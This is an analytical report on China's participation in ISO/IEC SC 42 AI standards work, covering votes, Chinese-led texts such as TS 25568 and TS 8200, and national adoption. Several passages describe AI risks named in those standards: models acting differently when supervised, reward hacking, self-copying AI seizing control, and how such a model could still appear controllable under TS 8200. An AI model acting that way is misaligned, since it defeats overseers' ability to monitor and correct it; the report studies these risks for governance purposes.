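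All six proposals came from Asian countries, and the British and American delegations objected to four each. The Chinese proposal drew the most abstentions, but two of the Indian ones drew more objections. The United States objected to all three Indian proposals, so opposition to China alone doesn't explain its objections. The resolutions don't record the reasons, but the objectors may have thought the committee already had too much work.

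China did not object to or abstain on any of the 34 resolutions, while Britain objected to six and the United States to four. China may have been satisfied with the programme, or its delegates may prefer to raise problems in the working groups, but one meeting is not enough evidence to tell which.

### How China organises its part

The mirror committee's secretariat is at the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which is under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. In July 2025 the mirror committee had 62 expert members, 602 member companies and 27 working groups, most of which write domestic standards. According to SESEC, the group that handles international work told the July meeting that it would submit more proposals to SC 42, turn Chinese standards into international ones, and seek leadership roles in AI governance, trustworthiness and data. By December,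 data was the only one of these fields in which China had a convenor, and it may already have had that post in July.

Companies do much of the drafting. Zhu (2024), in *China's Approach to AI Standardisation*, a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, found that every institution that had drafted China's national AI standards was either a private company or an academic institute. He calls the system "enterprise-led" but "state-guided". In his account, the state starts the process with plans and policies, supports the companies with committees and resources, then supervises them and publishes the standards. The state also represents China in ISO and IEC through SAC.

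The ministry's 2024 guidelines call for China to develop at least 50 national and sector standards for AI by 2026 and to take part in at least 20 international ones. The second target is vague. If taking part means having experts in the group that writes a text, China probably met the target some time ago, because it has experts in all five standing groups. If it means leading the work on a text, the eleven titles in SESEC's list are only about half the target.

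International work is also a small part of China's AI standards programme. By December 2025, China had planned 344 AI standards, 136 national and 208 for particular sectors. It had added 64 of these since July.

Chinese officials tend to measure success by numbers. Exovera's *A New “Great Game?”* (2022), a study that the US Congress ordered from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found that official documents emphasise the number of posts held, votes cast and Chinese standards converted into international ones. Several levels of government also subsidise standards work, with the highest rates for international standards. Sheehan and Feldgoise say that payments for each proposal have led Chinese firms to submit many weak proposals to some standards bodies. A rise in the number of proposals or experts may therefore be only a result of the subsidies.

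### The April 2026 symposium

On 8 April 2026, CESI brought more than 30 senior standards people to Beijing to discuss international AI standards. According to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026), they came from Huawei, Alibaba, Xiaomi, iFlytek, SenseTime, Hisense, ZTE, Ant Group and Sangfor, and from research institutes. Officials from the industry ministry, the commerce ministry and the market regulator to which SAC belongs also attended.

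The division of labour fits Zhu's description. CESI presented the national strategy for AI governance and standards. Huawei reported on SC 42. Alibaba reported on the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical protocols and is working on how AI agents connect to each other securely. A state research academy covered the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency.

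The motives stated at the meeting were commercial. Chinese AI companies that expand abroad adapt poorly to foreign rules, struggle to connect their products with technical standards and don't always meet international standards. The participants concluded that standards had become critical for entering foreign markets, getting other countries to recognise Chinese tests and complying with foreign law. In its plan for 2026, CESI similarly said it wanted closer ties with ANSI, the European standards organisations and others to create opportunities for Chinese products.

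A company with these aims has much more reason to want a single standard that its foreign customers accept than a Chinese standard that they ignore. It will still prefer a text that suits the products it already makes. SESEC's account of the symposium mentions no discussion of severe AI dangers, though it is short and may leave things out.

### What the rise in posts means

The figures for ISO as a whole look more dramatic than those for SC 42. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), from the United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney, draws on two decades of annual reports and web pages. It counts 21 Chinese secretariats and convenorships in ISO in 1998 and 373 in 2023, the third-largest national share. China also participates in 763 ISO committees, more than any major Western country. In IEC, China had 15 secretariats in 2024, up from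 six in 2012, while Germany had 38 and the United States 27.

But members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, still held 84 per cent of ISO's leadership posts in 2023. The Centre also compared each country's posts with its patents and scientific articles. European countries had more posts than their research output would predict, and China had fewer. The Centre concludes that China's rise mostly reflects its growth as an economy and as a source of new technology, and that no risk of capture is apparent yet.

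Sheehan and Feldgoise, who count only secretariats, found that China had 69 in ISO in 2021, slightly fewer than in 2016, and ranked sixth. Together, the two sets of figures suggest that most of China's recent growth has been in convenorships, which are also the posts it has gained in SC 42. A convenor runs one group, while a secretariat deals with every text in its committee.

The Carnegie article mainly argues against the view, common in Washington, that China is taking over standards bodies and bending them to its purposes. It reviews 15 submissions from American private-sector organisations, mostly industry associations, that NIST had asked about Chinese influence. One described an instance of undue influence, and two more asserted that the problem existed. The article acknowledges that respondents may have kept quiet for fear of a backlash in China or an excessive reaction in Washington.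 It also cites a 2021 press report that Chinese participants in two telecom meetings were under orders to vote for Huawei's proposal, but reports that standards professionals privately described such cases as exceptions.

They say manipulation usually fails because other experts must agree to a text and companies can ignore a bad standard. Companies' freedom to ignore standards is a weaker protection for AI than for many other technologies, because governments can write AI standards into law or purchasing rules. The need for agreement appears to have held up better in SC 42.

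Earlier concern was more about values. DigiChina, a project now hosted at Stanford University, published *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* in 2018, two months after SC 42 first met, in Beijing. The article linked that meeting to a Chinese white paper on AI standards, for which CESI had brought together more than two dozen companies, associations and academic bodies. Chinese officials wanted a "right to speak" in international rule-making, partly because they felt that others had written the rules of the internet without them. DigiChina warned that if they succeeded, technical organisations close to governments might gain influence at the expense of independent civil-society groups.

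Eight years later, such groups can take part in SC 42 but have little power. ISO's list of liaisons includes Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation, and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law can join individual working groups. As liaisons, they cannot vote. Standards committees limited outside groups in this way long before China became active in them.

Zhu shares some of DigiChina's concern. He cites a Chinese security standard for generative AI whose list of major risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values", and expects friction if China tries to spread such rules abroad. He also rejects the common European assumption that Chinese companies do what the state tells them. If he is right, the number of Chinese experts is a poor measure of the government's influence, because a Huawei engineer may be defending Huawei's products.

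Nationality can mislead in other cases too. The United States Studies Centre notes that one American company could pay for staff in London, Frankfurt, Singapore and Sydney to represent the countries where they work. ISO and IEC record which country each expert represents, but the Centre would also like to know who employs or sponsors them, which is hard to find out. An American company could therefore have more influence than a count by country shows, as could a Chinese company with offices in Europe.

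### Whether posts change texts or votes

None of these studies shows that a Chinese convenor or editor in SC 42 changed a text in China's favour, or that China's posts won it votes. The records allow a few partial tests.

One example is the Chinese proposal on describing machine-learning models, which came up in October 2024, when an American, David Boyd, was convenor of WG 2. The group recommended sending it to a ballot, and the committee did so although the American delegation objected. By July 2025 it was an approved project. Holding the convenorship therefore did not help the United States stop a project it opposed. This is how the rules are meant to work, since experts in a working group do not speak for their countries.

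China's standard on data quality shows much the same thing. Chinese experts led it in WG 2 while Americans convened the group, so China did not need the convenorship to get a text through. China now convenes WG 2, where the project on describing models was also due to go. It is still too early to compare how the group treats Chinese and other proposals under China's convenorship, since most projects take about three years.

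A third case comes from the parent committee, JTC 1, which met in Chengdu in November 2025. China sent 29 of the more than 100 delegates. SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025* credits China with promoting a new group on neuromorphic computing (computers modelled on the brain), and a Chinese expert became its convenor. ISO/IEC JTC 1's own record, *JTC 1 Plenary 10-14 November 2025, Chengdu, China*, confirms that the group exists but gives it only the task of analysing a trend report and making recommendations. China influenced the agenda, but the group has no mandate to write a standard.

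At the same meeting Japan, the United States and Britain questioned the scope of the subcommittee on brain–computer interfaces, which has a Chinese chair, Yu Yuntao. JTC 1 asked the subcommittee to report in May 2026 on its progress in updating that scope.

China's influence has been greatest in the ITU's standards branch, which has different rules. The United States Studies Centre cites research that found Chinese companies' share of contributions to the branch's telecommunications standards rose from 4 per cent in 2002 to 55 per cent in 2021. Exovera found no country as dominant in ISO as China is in the ITU. But Sheehan and Feldgoise report that many companies have stopped taking part in the ITU's work or following its standards, so China's influence there does not extend to part of the industry.

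ISO/IEC 42001, an SC 42 standard on which China had a vote, contains nothing like the list of forbidden content in the Chinese security standard and lets each organisation choose its own values and limits. This is only weak evidence that China has been unable to export its values, because it may never have tried to put them into this text.

A better test would compare successive drafts with each country's comments and the committee's replies, but ISO keeps SC 42's working documents behind a login for members. Exovera had the same problem in 2022, when it could count China's posts in ISO but could not trace China's part in the standards themselves. The United States Studies Centre has asked ISO and IEC to publish votes and proposals, and where possible contribution levels. This would let researchers check whether countries with more posts get more of their wording accepted.

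## What became of the safety texts that Chinese experts led?

Chinese experts have led eleven texts in SC 42, two of which deal directly with safety. ISO/IEC TS 25568, on the risks of generative AI, was still a draft in mid-2026. ISO/IEC TS 8200, on keeping automated AI systems under control, came out in April 2024, and the committee has since drafted a standard on human oversight that builds on it. The two texts give partial evidence on whether Chinese project leaders bring Chinese ideas about safety into the committee and on what Chinese companies take from it.

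### The proposal on generative AI

A planning group inside WG 3, the working group on trustworthiness, drew up the idea for TS 25568, and China's national body did not formally propose it. Filip links this group to a comparison of the committee's work with the AI risk management framework of NIST, the American standards agency. The committee's vote of 23 to 6, with 11 abstentions, only allowed a formal ballot to open.

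That ballot ran from 29 October 2024 to 22 January 2025. The proposal form, ISO/IEC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), lists SC 42 itself as the proposer and Qing An, who has an Alibaba e-mail address, as the proposed project leader. There appears to be no public record of the result, but the proposal must have passed, because the German standards body's page on the project gives a starting date of 12 February 2025.

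The form lists nine risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. The first is that easy access to knowledge, with CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) knowledge and malware as the two examples, could help malicious users harm society without specialised training. Four others, including invented answers and attacks through prompts, came up in the example of the electricity supplier's chatbot. The remaining four are faulty output that misleads other software, unethical content, copyright infringement, and manipulation of systems that learn from their users. The form pairs five of the nine risks with a benefit. For the first risk, the benefit is that the same easy access makes research more productive.

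The proposers claimed other gaps besides the missing controls in ISO/IEC 42001 and the missing objectives and risk sources in ISO/IEC 23894. They said that ISO/IEC 23894 lacked detail on the possible consequences of generative AI and what makes them more likely, and that no ISO standard identified who should deal with each risk. One company may supply the data, another train the model, a third adapt it and a fourth sell a service based on it. The proposers argued that making a company responsible for a risk it cannot control at its stage wastes effort.

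### What the outline contained

An outline accompanied the form. ISO's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* sets out eight objectives for organisations to consider when they look for risks and compares each with the objectives for earlier kinds of AI.

| Objective | Compared with earlier AI | Example of what could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human autonomy | Refined | A model behaves differently when nobody supervises it |
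| No catastrophic threat from generated knowledge | New | A model makes CBRN information easier to get, or helps with hacking |
| No incitement or deception across society | Larger impact | A chatbot encourages self-harm |
| Accuracy | New | A model invents facts |
| Privacy and copyright | Refined | Output reveals personal information |
| Transparency and accountability | Larger impact | Users do not know they are dealing with AI |
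| Fairness | Larger impact | A system works worse for some groups |
| Security and resilience | Refined | Attackers poison the training data |

The text under the heading on catastrophic threats is broader and weaker than the heading suggests. It lists easier access to CBRN information alongside obscene content, mass-produced false information and emotional attachment to chatbots. Its main instruction is that "generated knowledge shall fully consider" its influence on the safety and stability of society. This does not establish who has to act, because a model's output cannot consider anything. The passage also sets no test or limit for how much help a model may give.

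The outline is more precise about loss of control. One objective is to avoid "uncontrollable model autonomy", such as a model learning to act differently under supervision to earn higher rewards, or changing the inputs it will later receive. The outline attributes the first problem to reinforcement learning with human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. These examples, and terms such as "reward hacking" and "value lock-in", are common in English-language research on AI safety, so whoever wrote the outline probably knew that research well.

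The outline also divides responsibility for training data, algorithms and human feedback among the developers of foundation models (large general models that others adapt), data suppliers and the companies that fine-tune the models. It assigns responsibility for malicious use to the AI provider and regulators. It reasons that malicious users are difficult to manage at the level of the model, so the companies that run platforms and services have to do it, and that no single party should be accountable for what those users do.

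A company that runs a service can watch accounts and block them, but a developer can also keep dangerous material out of the training data or train the model to refuse. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, users can run it without a provider. The proposed division suits companies that publish their models, such as Alibaba. It would suit American developers of open models just as well, so it seems to serve a commercial interest more than a national one.

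The clauses on analysing risks, treating them and choosing controls contained only headings, so the national bodies that voted on the proposal had a list of dangers but nothing yet on how to measure or reduce them.

### The draft after the ballot

The proposers planned to have a committee draft by August 2025 and to publish in January 2027. The draft went out for comment almost nine months late, on 8 May 2026, according to the Serbian standards body's catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2026). Members had until late August at the latest to comment. Publication in January 2027 is still possible if the comments are mild, but a second ballot like the one for TS 12791 would rule it out.

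The committee draft does not appear to be public, so it is not yet possible to tell whether the passage on CBRN survived. The text still has a place for it, because the scope in the Serbian catalogue has the same wording as in 2024 and still starts with the objectives, where the outline dealt with CBRN. The related projects on the proposal form offer no obvious alternative place for it. For security, the form refers readers to a separate draft, ISO/IEC 27090, which covers attacks on AI systems but not attacks that people carry out with an AI system's help. However, any delegation could have objected to the passage as too vague or outside the committee's competence, and the experts may have shortened it or moved it to the introduction.

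### The Chinese national version

Alibaba Cloud staff began drafting a Chinese national standard on managing the risks of generative AI before the international text, TS 25568, was finished. SESEC observed a discussion of the proposed standard at the Chinese mirror committee's meetings on 24–26 December 2025. Its main drafters came from Alibaba Cloud and were also contributing to TS 25568. They had based their draft on the international draft's framework and wanted the two projects to run on the same timetable.

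Asked whether China would adopt the international text, the Alibaba Cloud expert replied that the drafters of the Chinese standard would borrow its framework, but that its technical specifications were unlikely to apply directly in China. The changes would be too large even for a modified adoption, a national edition that departs from the international text in limited and identified ways. Most of the Chinese experts welcomed the proposal for a Chinese standard, and many wanted to publish it before the ISO text, partly for a "first-mover advantage".

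SESEC does not record which specifications the expert meant. The framework presumably includes the objectives, the stages of a system's life and who is responsible at each stage. The specifications would be the methods for judging a risk and the controls that reduce it. The 2024 outline had only headings for these methods and controls.

Both the international text and the Chinese one could list harmful chatbot output as a risk, place it at the stage when the system is in use, and make the company that runs the service responsible for handling it. The international text can leave each company to decide what counts as harmful, as ISO/IEC 42001 does. A Chinese company needs a more definite answer because its regulator already has rules on this, such as the one on "core socialist values" in the security standard that Zhu cites. A national standard that left the definition to each company would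 do little to help companies satisfy that regulator, while an international standard that copied the Chinese rule would have trouble getting two-thirds of the votes.

Timing may explain the difference between the two texts. In December 2025 the international text was still a working draft, so there was nothing finished to adopt, and the Chinese experts were in a hurry. Misunderstanding or China's exclusion from the drafting can't explain the difference, because the same engineers worked on both texts.

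An earlier case suggests that timing was not the only reason. In October 2025, China published GB/T 46347, a standard for assessing how well an organisation manages AI risk. According to SESEC, its description of the risk management process drew on ISO/IEC 23894, which was finished in 2023, but the Chinese standard neither adopted nor modified that text. Its drafters added their own grades of risk and a numerical method for assigning an AI product to one. Here too, the Chinese drafters took the steps from the international text but decided for themselves how much risk is serious.

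A common structure is still useful because a company that has sorted its risks by stage and responsible party for one text can reuse that work for the other, and engineers in two countries can quickly find the matching passages. But a test result that satisfies the Chinese text would not show conformity with the international one, and vice versa. If both texts kept the heading on catastrophic threats, China and the other members would have named the same danger without agreeing on how much help a model may give with a weapon.

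Chinese leadership of a project is also a poor predictor of whether China will use the resulting text. The company whose engineer led TS 25568 did not expect to apply the document's specifications in China.

### How TS 8200 defines control

Work on TS 8200 began in August 2021, before the current generation of chatbots, under a Chinese editor, Xiaoqi Cao. ISO/IEC reasoned that the behaviour of neural networks cannot be fully explained and can therefore surprise people, so someone needs to be able to step in.

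ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) describes controllability as the property that lets a controller intervene in how an AI system works. A system is controllable if it can show the controller what state it is in and can accept and carry out the controller's instructions to change that state.

Most of the other definitions break this idea into parts. Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers' invoices.

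| Term | Meaning | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | An authorised person or other outside agent that performs a control | The accounts clerk |
| Control point | A part of the interface where a controller can act | A pause button and a payment limit |
| Span of control | The control points available for a specific purpose | The clerk can pause payments but not raise the limit |
| Engagement of control | A controller takes over a set of control points | The clerk takes over, and the agent confirms it |
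| Disengagement of control | A controller releases them | The clerk logs out of the controls |
| Transfer of control | The controller changes | The clerk hands over to the manager at the end of a shift |
| Safe state | A state that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control | The agent is paused with no payment half made |
| Out of control state | An unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions | The connection fails and the agent continues to pay |

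TS 8200 separates safety from correct operation. If the agent wrongly refuses a valid invoice, it has failed, but it may still be in a safe state. An agent that pays every invoice correctly while nobody can reach it is operating as specified but is out of control, and a company that checked only the accuracy of the payments would miss this.

### What designers should provide

The specification's guidance on handing over control runs from initial design to testing. Designers should identify the states a system can be in and make each one visible to qualified people, for instance through logs. Each state should last long enough for someone to test it or act on it. Designers can also choose the points at which one controller may take over from another. Ideally, the handover takes a reasonable amount of time and energy, is not too complicated, and hardly interrupts either side.

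During a handover, the clerk may not know whether the last payment has gone out, and the agent may not know whether the clerk has finished giving instructions. The designers are supposed to remove or reduce such doubts beforehand. They also need to plan for a failed change of state, after which the system can return to its previous state and either stay there or try again.

Some effects are irreversible. TS 8200 gives material processing and manufacturing as areas where this needs particular care. The shop needs the same care, because a supplier may have spent a mistaken payment before the clerk regains control of the agent. The clerk's pause button is therefore more useful if the agent holds large payments for an hour before sending them.

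The clauses on testing include separate checks on whether the controls work and how well they work, and a further review after the system has been in use. Other clauses set general requirements, add further ones for systems that keep learning after release, and sort systems into levels of controllability.

The approach suits machines with a known set of states better than it suits large AI models, as the drafters acknowledge. Nobody can determine all of a deep-learning model's possible outputs in advance, so it can always have states that its designers have not identified. If someone tricked the shop's agent with a forged invoice, its logs would show an ordinary invoice payment.

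The first of the two conditions for controllability also depends on the system reporting its state accurately. A model that acts differently under supervision, as described in the TS 25568 outline, would not meet it. An engineer who used only the definitions in TS 8200 could still conclude that such a model was controllable, because it reported its state and obeyed instructions whenever anyone checked.

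### The later standard on human oversight

TS 8200 describes controllability as a technical prerequisite for human oversight, but it does not require the controller to be human. The controller can be another program, which may itself use machine learning to decide when to intervene.

ISO/IEC 42105 covers "human control and monitoring of AI systems" and extends TS 8200, according to the scope in ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). The members accepted the project in August 2023, about eight months before TS 8200 was published. Filip describes it as building on the technical and terminology groundwork of TS 8200. It is planned as a full international standard, but one that gives guidance.

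The editor of ISO/IEC's draft on oversight is Takashi Egawa of Japan, who also co-edited the committee's report on functional safety, the engineering of equipment that must work correctly to prevent harm. While drafting, the group kept track of regional legal requirements on oversight. The enquiry ballot was planned for February 2025 but opened on 24 November that year. German readers could comment on the draft until 16 February 2026. A companion project on how organisations should govern and manage oversight was less advanced. In October 2024, the group decided that the proposal needed more work, and Egawa handed its preparation to a Canadian.

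ISO/IEC 42105 is the clearest case of a Chinese-led safety text influencing another text. Its experts, working under a Japanese editor, chose to extend the earlier text's concepts instead of starting again. The influence is limited to engineering concepts and does not determine when a person must be able to overrule a machine.

Europe, like China, is writing its own text on human oversight alongside the international one. The third part of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is a German edition of the European committee JTC 21's draft and was open for public comment until 7 October 2026.

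### Whether either text carries a Chinese norm

TS 8200 does not appear to define control in a distinctly Chinese way. It requires a controller to be authorised but does not specify by whom, so the controller could be an employee, a regulator or a government agency. Most of the definitions it borrows come from older international standards on software, systems engineering and safety. Four of its 31 definitions come from the Chinese-led standard on knowledge engineering, but these concern ways of representing knowledge, and none of the definitions of control depends on them.

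Sweden approved an identical edition of ISO/IEC's specification seven weeks after publication, and the Canadian standards body CSA has also adopted it without technical change. Standards bodies often adopt ISO texts routinely, so these adoptions are better evidence of a lack of objections than of support.

One line in the outline for TS 25568 could carry a Chinese norm. Under accuracy, generated content needs to "align with mainstream social values and objective laws". "Objective laws" probably translates a phrase common in Chinese official writing that refers to how nature and society work, not to legislation. The line is much milder than the rule on "core socialist values" because it names no values and does not define "mainstream". A Swedish company could take it to mean Swedish values. The fairness objective is even in tension with this line, since it calls for content that reflects "various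 preferences in society".

Still, the line treats agreement with majority values as part of accuracy. A government that wants chatbots to avoid unpopular opinions could cite it, and a company that wants its chatbot to give a true but unwelcome answer would find it harder to claim that it follows the guidance. The phrase occurs in only one bullet point, so other delegations could have asked to remove it at the committee stage without changing the rest of the text. The published version will show whether it was removed.

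## How do the standards enter Chinese, European, American and other national rules?

An SC 42 standard has no legal force when it is published. National standards bodies can republish it, legislatures can cite it and public buyers can require it, and each can change the text or leave parts out. China, Europe and the United States have republished ISO/IEC 42001 almost word for word. But China and the EU write their own texts for rules that define which risks matter and how much risk is too much.

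### How a voluntary text gains force

The simplest route is adoption. In an identical adoption, a national body publishes the international text as its own, translating it if necessary and making only editorial changes, such as a new title. A national body can also adopt the text with modifications, or write its own standard that borrows ideas from the international one. A company that meets such a standard cannot claim to meet the international text.

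Adoption alone rarely changes what companies do. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, who said that ISO/IEC 42001 and some other standards were coming into use but that take-up was generally low. Companies readily follow standards that make their products work together, because they benefit directly. A safety standard mainly protects other people, so companies usually need pressure from regulators or customers, or concern for their reputation, to follow it.

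A law can make a voluntary standard mandatory by requiring companies to follow it, which saves the legislature from writing the technical rules itself. A law can also reward companies that follow a standard without requiring them to. For example, under the EU's presumption of conformity, authorities presume that a company that follows a harmonised standard complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers. A company that does not follow the standard must show compliance in some other way.

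Governments can apply a standard through public purchasing without passing a new law. If a ministry or state-owned bank refuses suppliers that do not meet the standard, those suppliers will treat it as compulsory.

Governments also publish mappings, often called crosswalks, which match passages of one framework with passages on the same topic in another. Mappings are not binding, but they let a company reuse work done for one framework when a customer asks about the other.

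### The WTO rule and its exceptions

Trade law gives governments another reason to use international standards. The World Trade Organization's (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade is meant to keep governments from using technical rules to shut out foreign products. Under Article 2.4, governments should base technical regulations on the relevant international standards, where these exist. A manufacturer can then design and test a product once for many markets.

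The same article lets a government depart from an international standard that would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to reach a legitimate goal. Roberts and Ziosi call the exceptions broad and say that national rules diverge in practice as a result. The agreement's examples of legitimate goals include national security and the protection of human health or safety, so a government can argue that almost any AI rule serves one. China could defend a rule on chatbot content on national security grounds, and the EU could defend extra tests for medical software on health grounds.

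The WTO rule probably matters less for AI than for electrical plugs, because the agreement covers trade in goods and companies sell much of their AI as an online service. A government could also base a regulation on ISO/IEC 42001 and add its own limits without contradicting the standard, which doesn't set them. The rule therefore gives governments a reason to share procedures but little reason to share limits.

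### China's edition of ISO/IEC 42001

China was planning a national standard on AI management systems before the international one was finished. A Chinese standards library's catalogue entry for *Artificial intelligence—Management system* (NDLS, 2022) dates the project to 30 December 2022, almost a year before ISO/IEC 42001 was published.

Four days after ISO/IEC 42001 appeared in December 2023, China's mirror committee met in Xi'an and announced that it would convert the text "in an identical manner". SESEC's *The Plenary Meeting of SAC/TC28/SC42 Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes the wider policy behind this. To avoid duplicating work, SAC wants to convert, in principle, all SC 42 standards "that should be converted", which leaves SAC to decide which ones qualify. The mirror committee also expected the national accreditation authority to support ISO/IEC 42001 as it had supported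 ISO 9000, the quality standards on which many Chinese exporters hold certificates.

The Chinese edition of ISO/IEC 42001, the Standardization Administration of China's *GB/T 45081-2024* (2024), came out on 28 November 2024 and took effect the same day. An English translation of its foreword describes the text as "equivalent" to the international standard and lists one editorial change, a shorter title. "Equivalent" is probably a loose translation of the Chinese term for identical adoption, since the foreword lists no technical changes and the mirror committee had announced an identical text. The Chinese edition also has all four annexes and, if it is identical, includes the optional guidance on universal human rights and on protecting staff who report concerns.

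The drafters came from CESI, Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Ant, the phone maker OPPO and a power-grid company, among others. One of CESI's certification companies also took part, so a future seller of certificates helped prepare the text. The first main drafter listed is Sun Ning, who apparently convenes SC 42's working group on computational approaches.

Chinese national standards marked "GB" are mandatory, and those marked "GB/T" are voluntary. China also publishes guidance documents, marked "GB/Z", for subjects that are still developing. According to SESEC, experts told a mirror committee meeting in December 2025 that guidance on AI agents and on grading smart devices might later become voluntary or even mandatory standards.

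### GB/T 46347 and the grading of organisations

China's standard GB/T 46347 borrows from the international guidance on risk, ISO/IEC 23894, without adopting it. It began in 2022 as a Chinese industry association's standard. By the end of 2023, the mirror committee's secretariat had decided to start again because the text was too limited to become a national standard.

The Standardization Administration of China's *GB/T 46347-2025* (2025) is still based largely on international standards. According to its introduction, the risk management process comes mainly from GB/T 24353, an identical adoption of ISO 31000, the general guideline on risk. The standard adds material from ISO/IEC 23894 on how the process applies to AI, and it keeps ISO's definition of risk. Its third source is an AI safety framework by TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards.

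ISO/IEC 23894 gives advice, so nobody can fail it. GB/T 46347 tells an assessor how to grade an organisation in six areas:

- planning
- communication
- assessment of risks
- treatment of risks
- monitoring
- review

The organisation receives a score and a level, from "initial" up to "optimisation". An annex recommends weights for the different parts of the assessment. If an assessor gave risk assessment a weight of 30 per cent and the other five areas 14 per cent each, a company that scored 50 out of 100 for risk assessment and 90 for everything else would get 78 overall. A company can therefore get a respectable total despite a serious weakness in one area, unless the scheme also sets a minimum for each.

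SESEC's report of December 2025 described the scoring as a way to grade an AI product, but the standard's scope refers to an organisation's capabilities. Depending on its procedures, a company could therefore reach the top level with a dangerous system or come out at the bottom with a harmless one.

The standard is also more specific than ISO/IEC 42001 about what can go wrong. SESEC lists the standard's core sources of risk as algorithmic discrimination, biased data, invasion of privacy, misuse of deepfakes and "information cocoons", the narrow range of content people see when a service keeps showing them what they already like. The introduction also gives "ideological erosion" as an example of an ethical risk. A European drafter might accept the worry about cocoons, which resembles the Western debate about filter bubbles, but would probably object that "ideological erosion" doesn't specify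 whose ideology is at risk.

The standard is voluntary, but CESI has announced pilot assessments in software, internet services, finance and the defence industry. The drafters included an aircraft design institute, a shipbuilding institute, an information centre for the arms industry and the Chinese branch of Siemens. SESEC expects state-affiliated and large private companies in China to start asking their European suppliers for assessments, which could make the standard a condition of market access in practice. This would be an example of the purchasing route, but the pilots are recent and SESEC bases its forecast on how earlier voluntary standards developed.

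### TC260's safety governance framework

Although TC260 is formally a committee of SAC, it works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet regulator. It turns much of China's content regulation into standards, but it is separate from the mirror committee and does not deal with SC 42.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, published in September 2024, divides AI risks into those of the technology itself and those from its use. The first group covers models, data and computing systems. The second covers cyberspace, the real world, "cognition" and ethics.

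The framework lists information cocoons as a cognitive risk, alongside "cognitive warfare", which includes spreading fake news and using social media bots to shape public values. The real-world risks include AI that makes it easier for non-experts to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that designs cyber weapons. The ethical risks include a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself and tries to take control from humans. Under the framework, developers should keep sensitive data on weapons out of training material, and the end use of AI systems should become easier to trace. The framework sets no level of ability at which a developer must stop.

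Some entries would be unlikely to pass a vote in SC 42. The supply chain section, for instance, includes the risk that "certain countries" use export restrictions to disrupt the AI industry, a barely veiled reference to American chip controls.

GB/T 46347's drafters do not state which version of the framework they used. Version 2.0 came out on 15 September 2025, only twenty days before the standard did, so they must have worked mainly from version 1.0. SESEC lists information cocoons among the standard's core risks, but not weapons or loss of control, although both were already in version 1.0. SESEC's list may be incomplete. The standard may also omit them because it is about organisations that apply AI systems, such as shopping platforms, for which information cocoons are a more relevant risk than biological weapons.

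Version 2.0 covers severe dangers more fully. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in the Carnegie Endowment article *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point to its treatment of weapons knowledge in AI training, models that anyone can download, and loss of human control. Its proposed remedies for loss of control include circuit breakers and a "one-click" way to stop a system in extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer still expect China's priority to remain control over politically sensitive content, the main motive for its binding AI rules so far.

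The new version also grades risk. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) lists five levels, from low to "extremely serious", based on where the AI is used, how intelligent it is and how many people it reaches. Under ISO/IEC 42001, each company judges its own risk. TC260 wants each sector's regulators to adapt the grades to their field, so a company's own assessment would no longer be final.

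The framework is not binding, and neither is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, with which Sheehan and Singer compare it. They expect China to turn its version into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. Some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by the time version 2.0 appeared. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard on grading risk.

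One of TC260's texts, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), is already a national standard. The Standardization Administration of China issued it in April 2025, and it took effect in November. According to an introduction to the English translation, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, it is doubtful how far China can enforce the stricter measures while its AI companies compete so fiercely. A detailed national rule may therefore constrain companies less than its wording implies.

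The mirror committee also writes standards to support binding regulation. In December 2025 it published three on large AI models, covering general requirements, testing and the maturity of services, to support China's rules on synthetic content and generative AI. At that month's meeting, a CESI official said that Chinese developers had relied on foreign chips, models and test methods, and that China was moving towards a "closed loop" of domestic ones. The Alibaba Cloud engineers' decision to write their own standard on generative AI risks fits this trend. An identical edition of ISO/IEC 42001 does not hinder it, because that standard contains no test methods.

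### European standards and the AI Act

CEN and CENELEC have adopted several ISO/IEC texts through their joint AI committee, JTC 21. They adopted the vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, in 2023, and CEN/CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023/prA1* records a May 2024 project to add the standard's first amendment. The European edition of ISO/IEC 23894 followed in 2024. The European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 came in March 2026, more than 15 months after the Chinese edition.

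Some European countries adopted ISO/IEC 42001 before the European edition came out. A retailer's page for ISO (2023) lists identical Danish, Norwegian and Swedish editions from 2023 and 2024. CEN-CENELEC gave all their members until September 2026 to publish or endorse the European edition and withdraw any conflicting national standard. Slovenia published its edition in May.

Companies that follow a European standard are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act only after the European Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal as a harmonised standard for the Act. The foreword to the European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 does not mention the Act.

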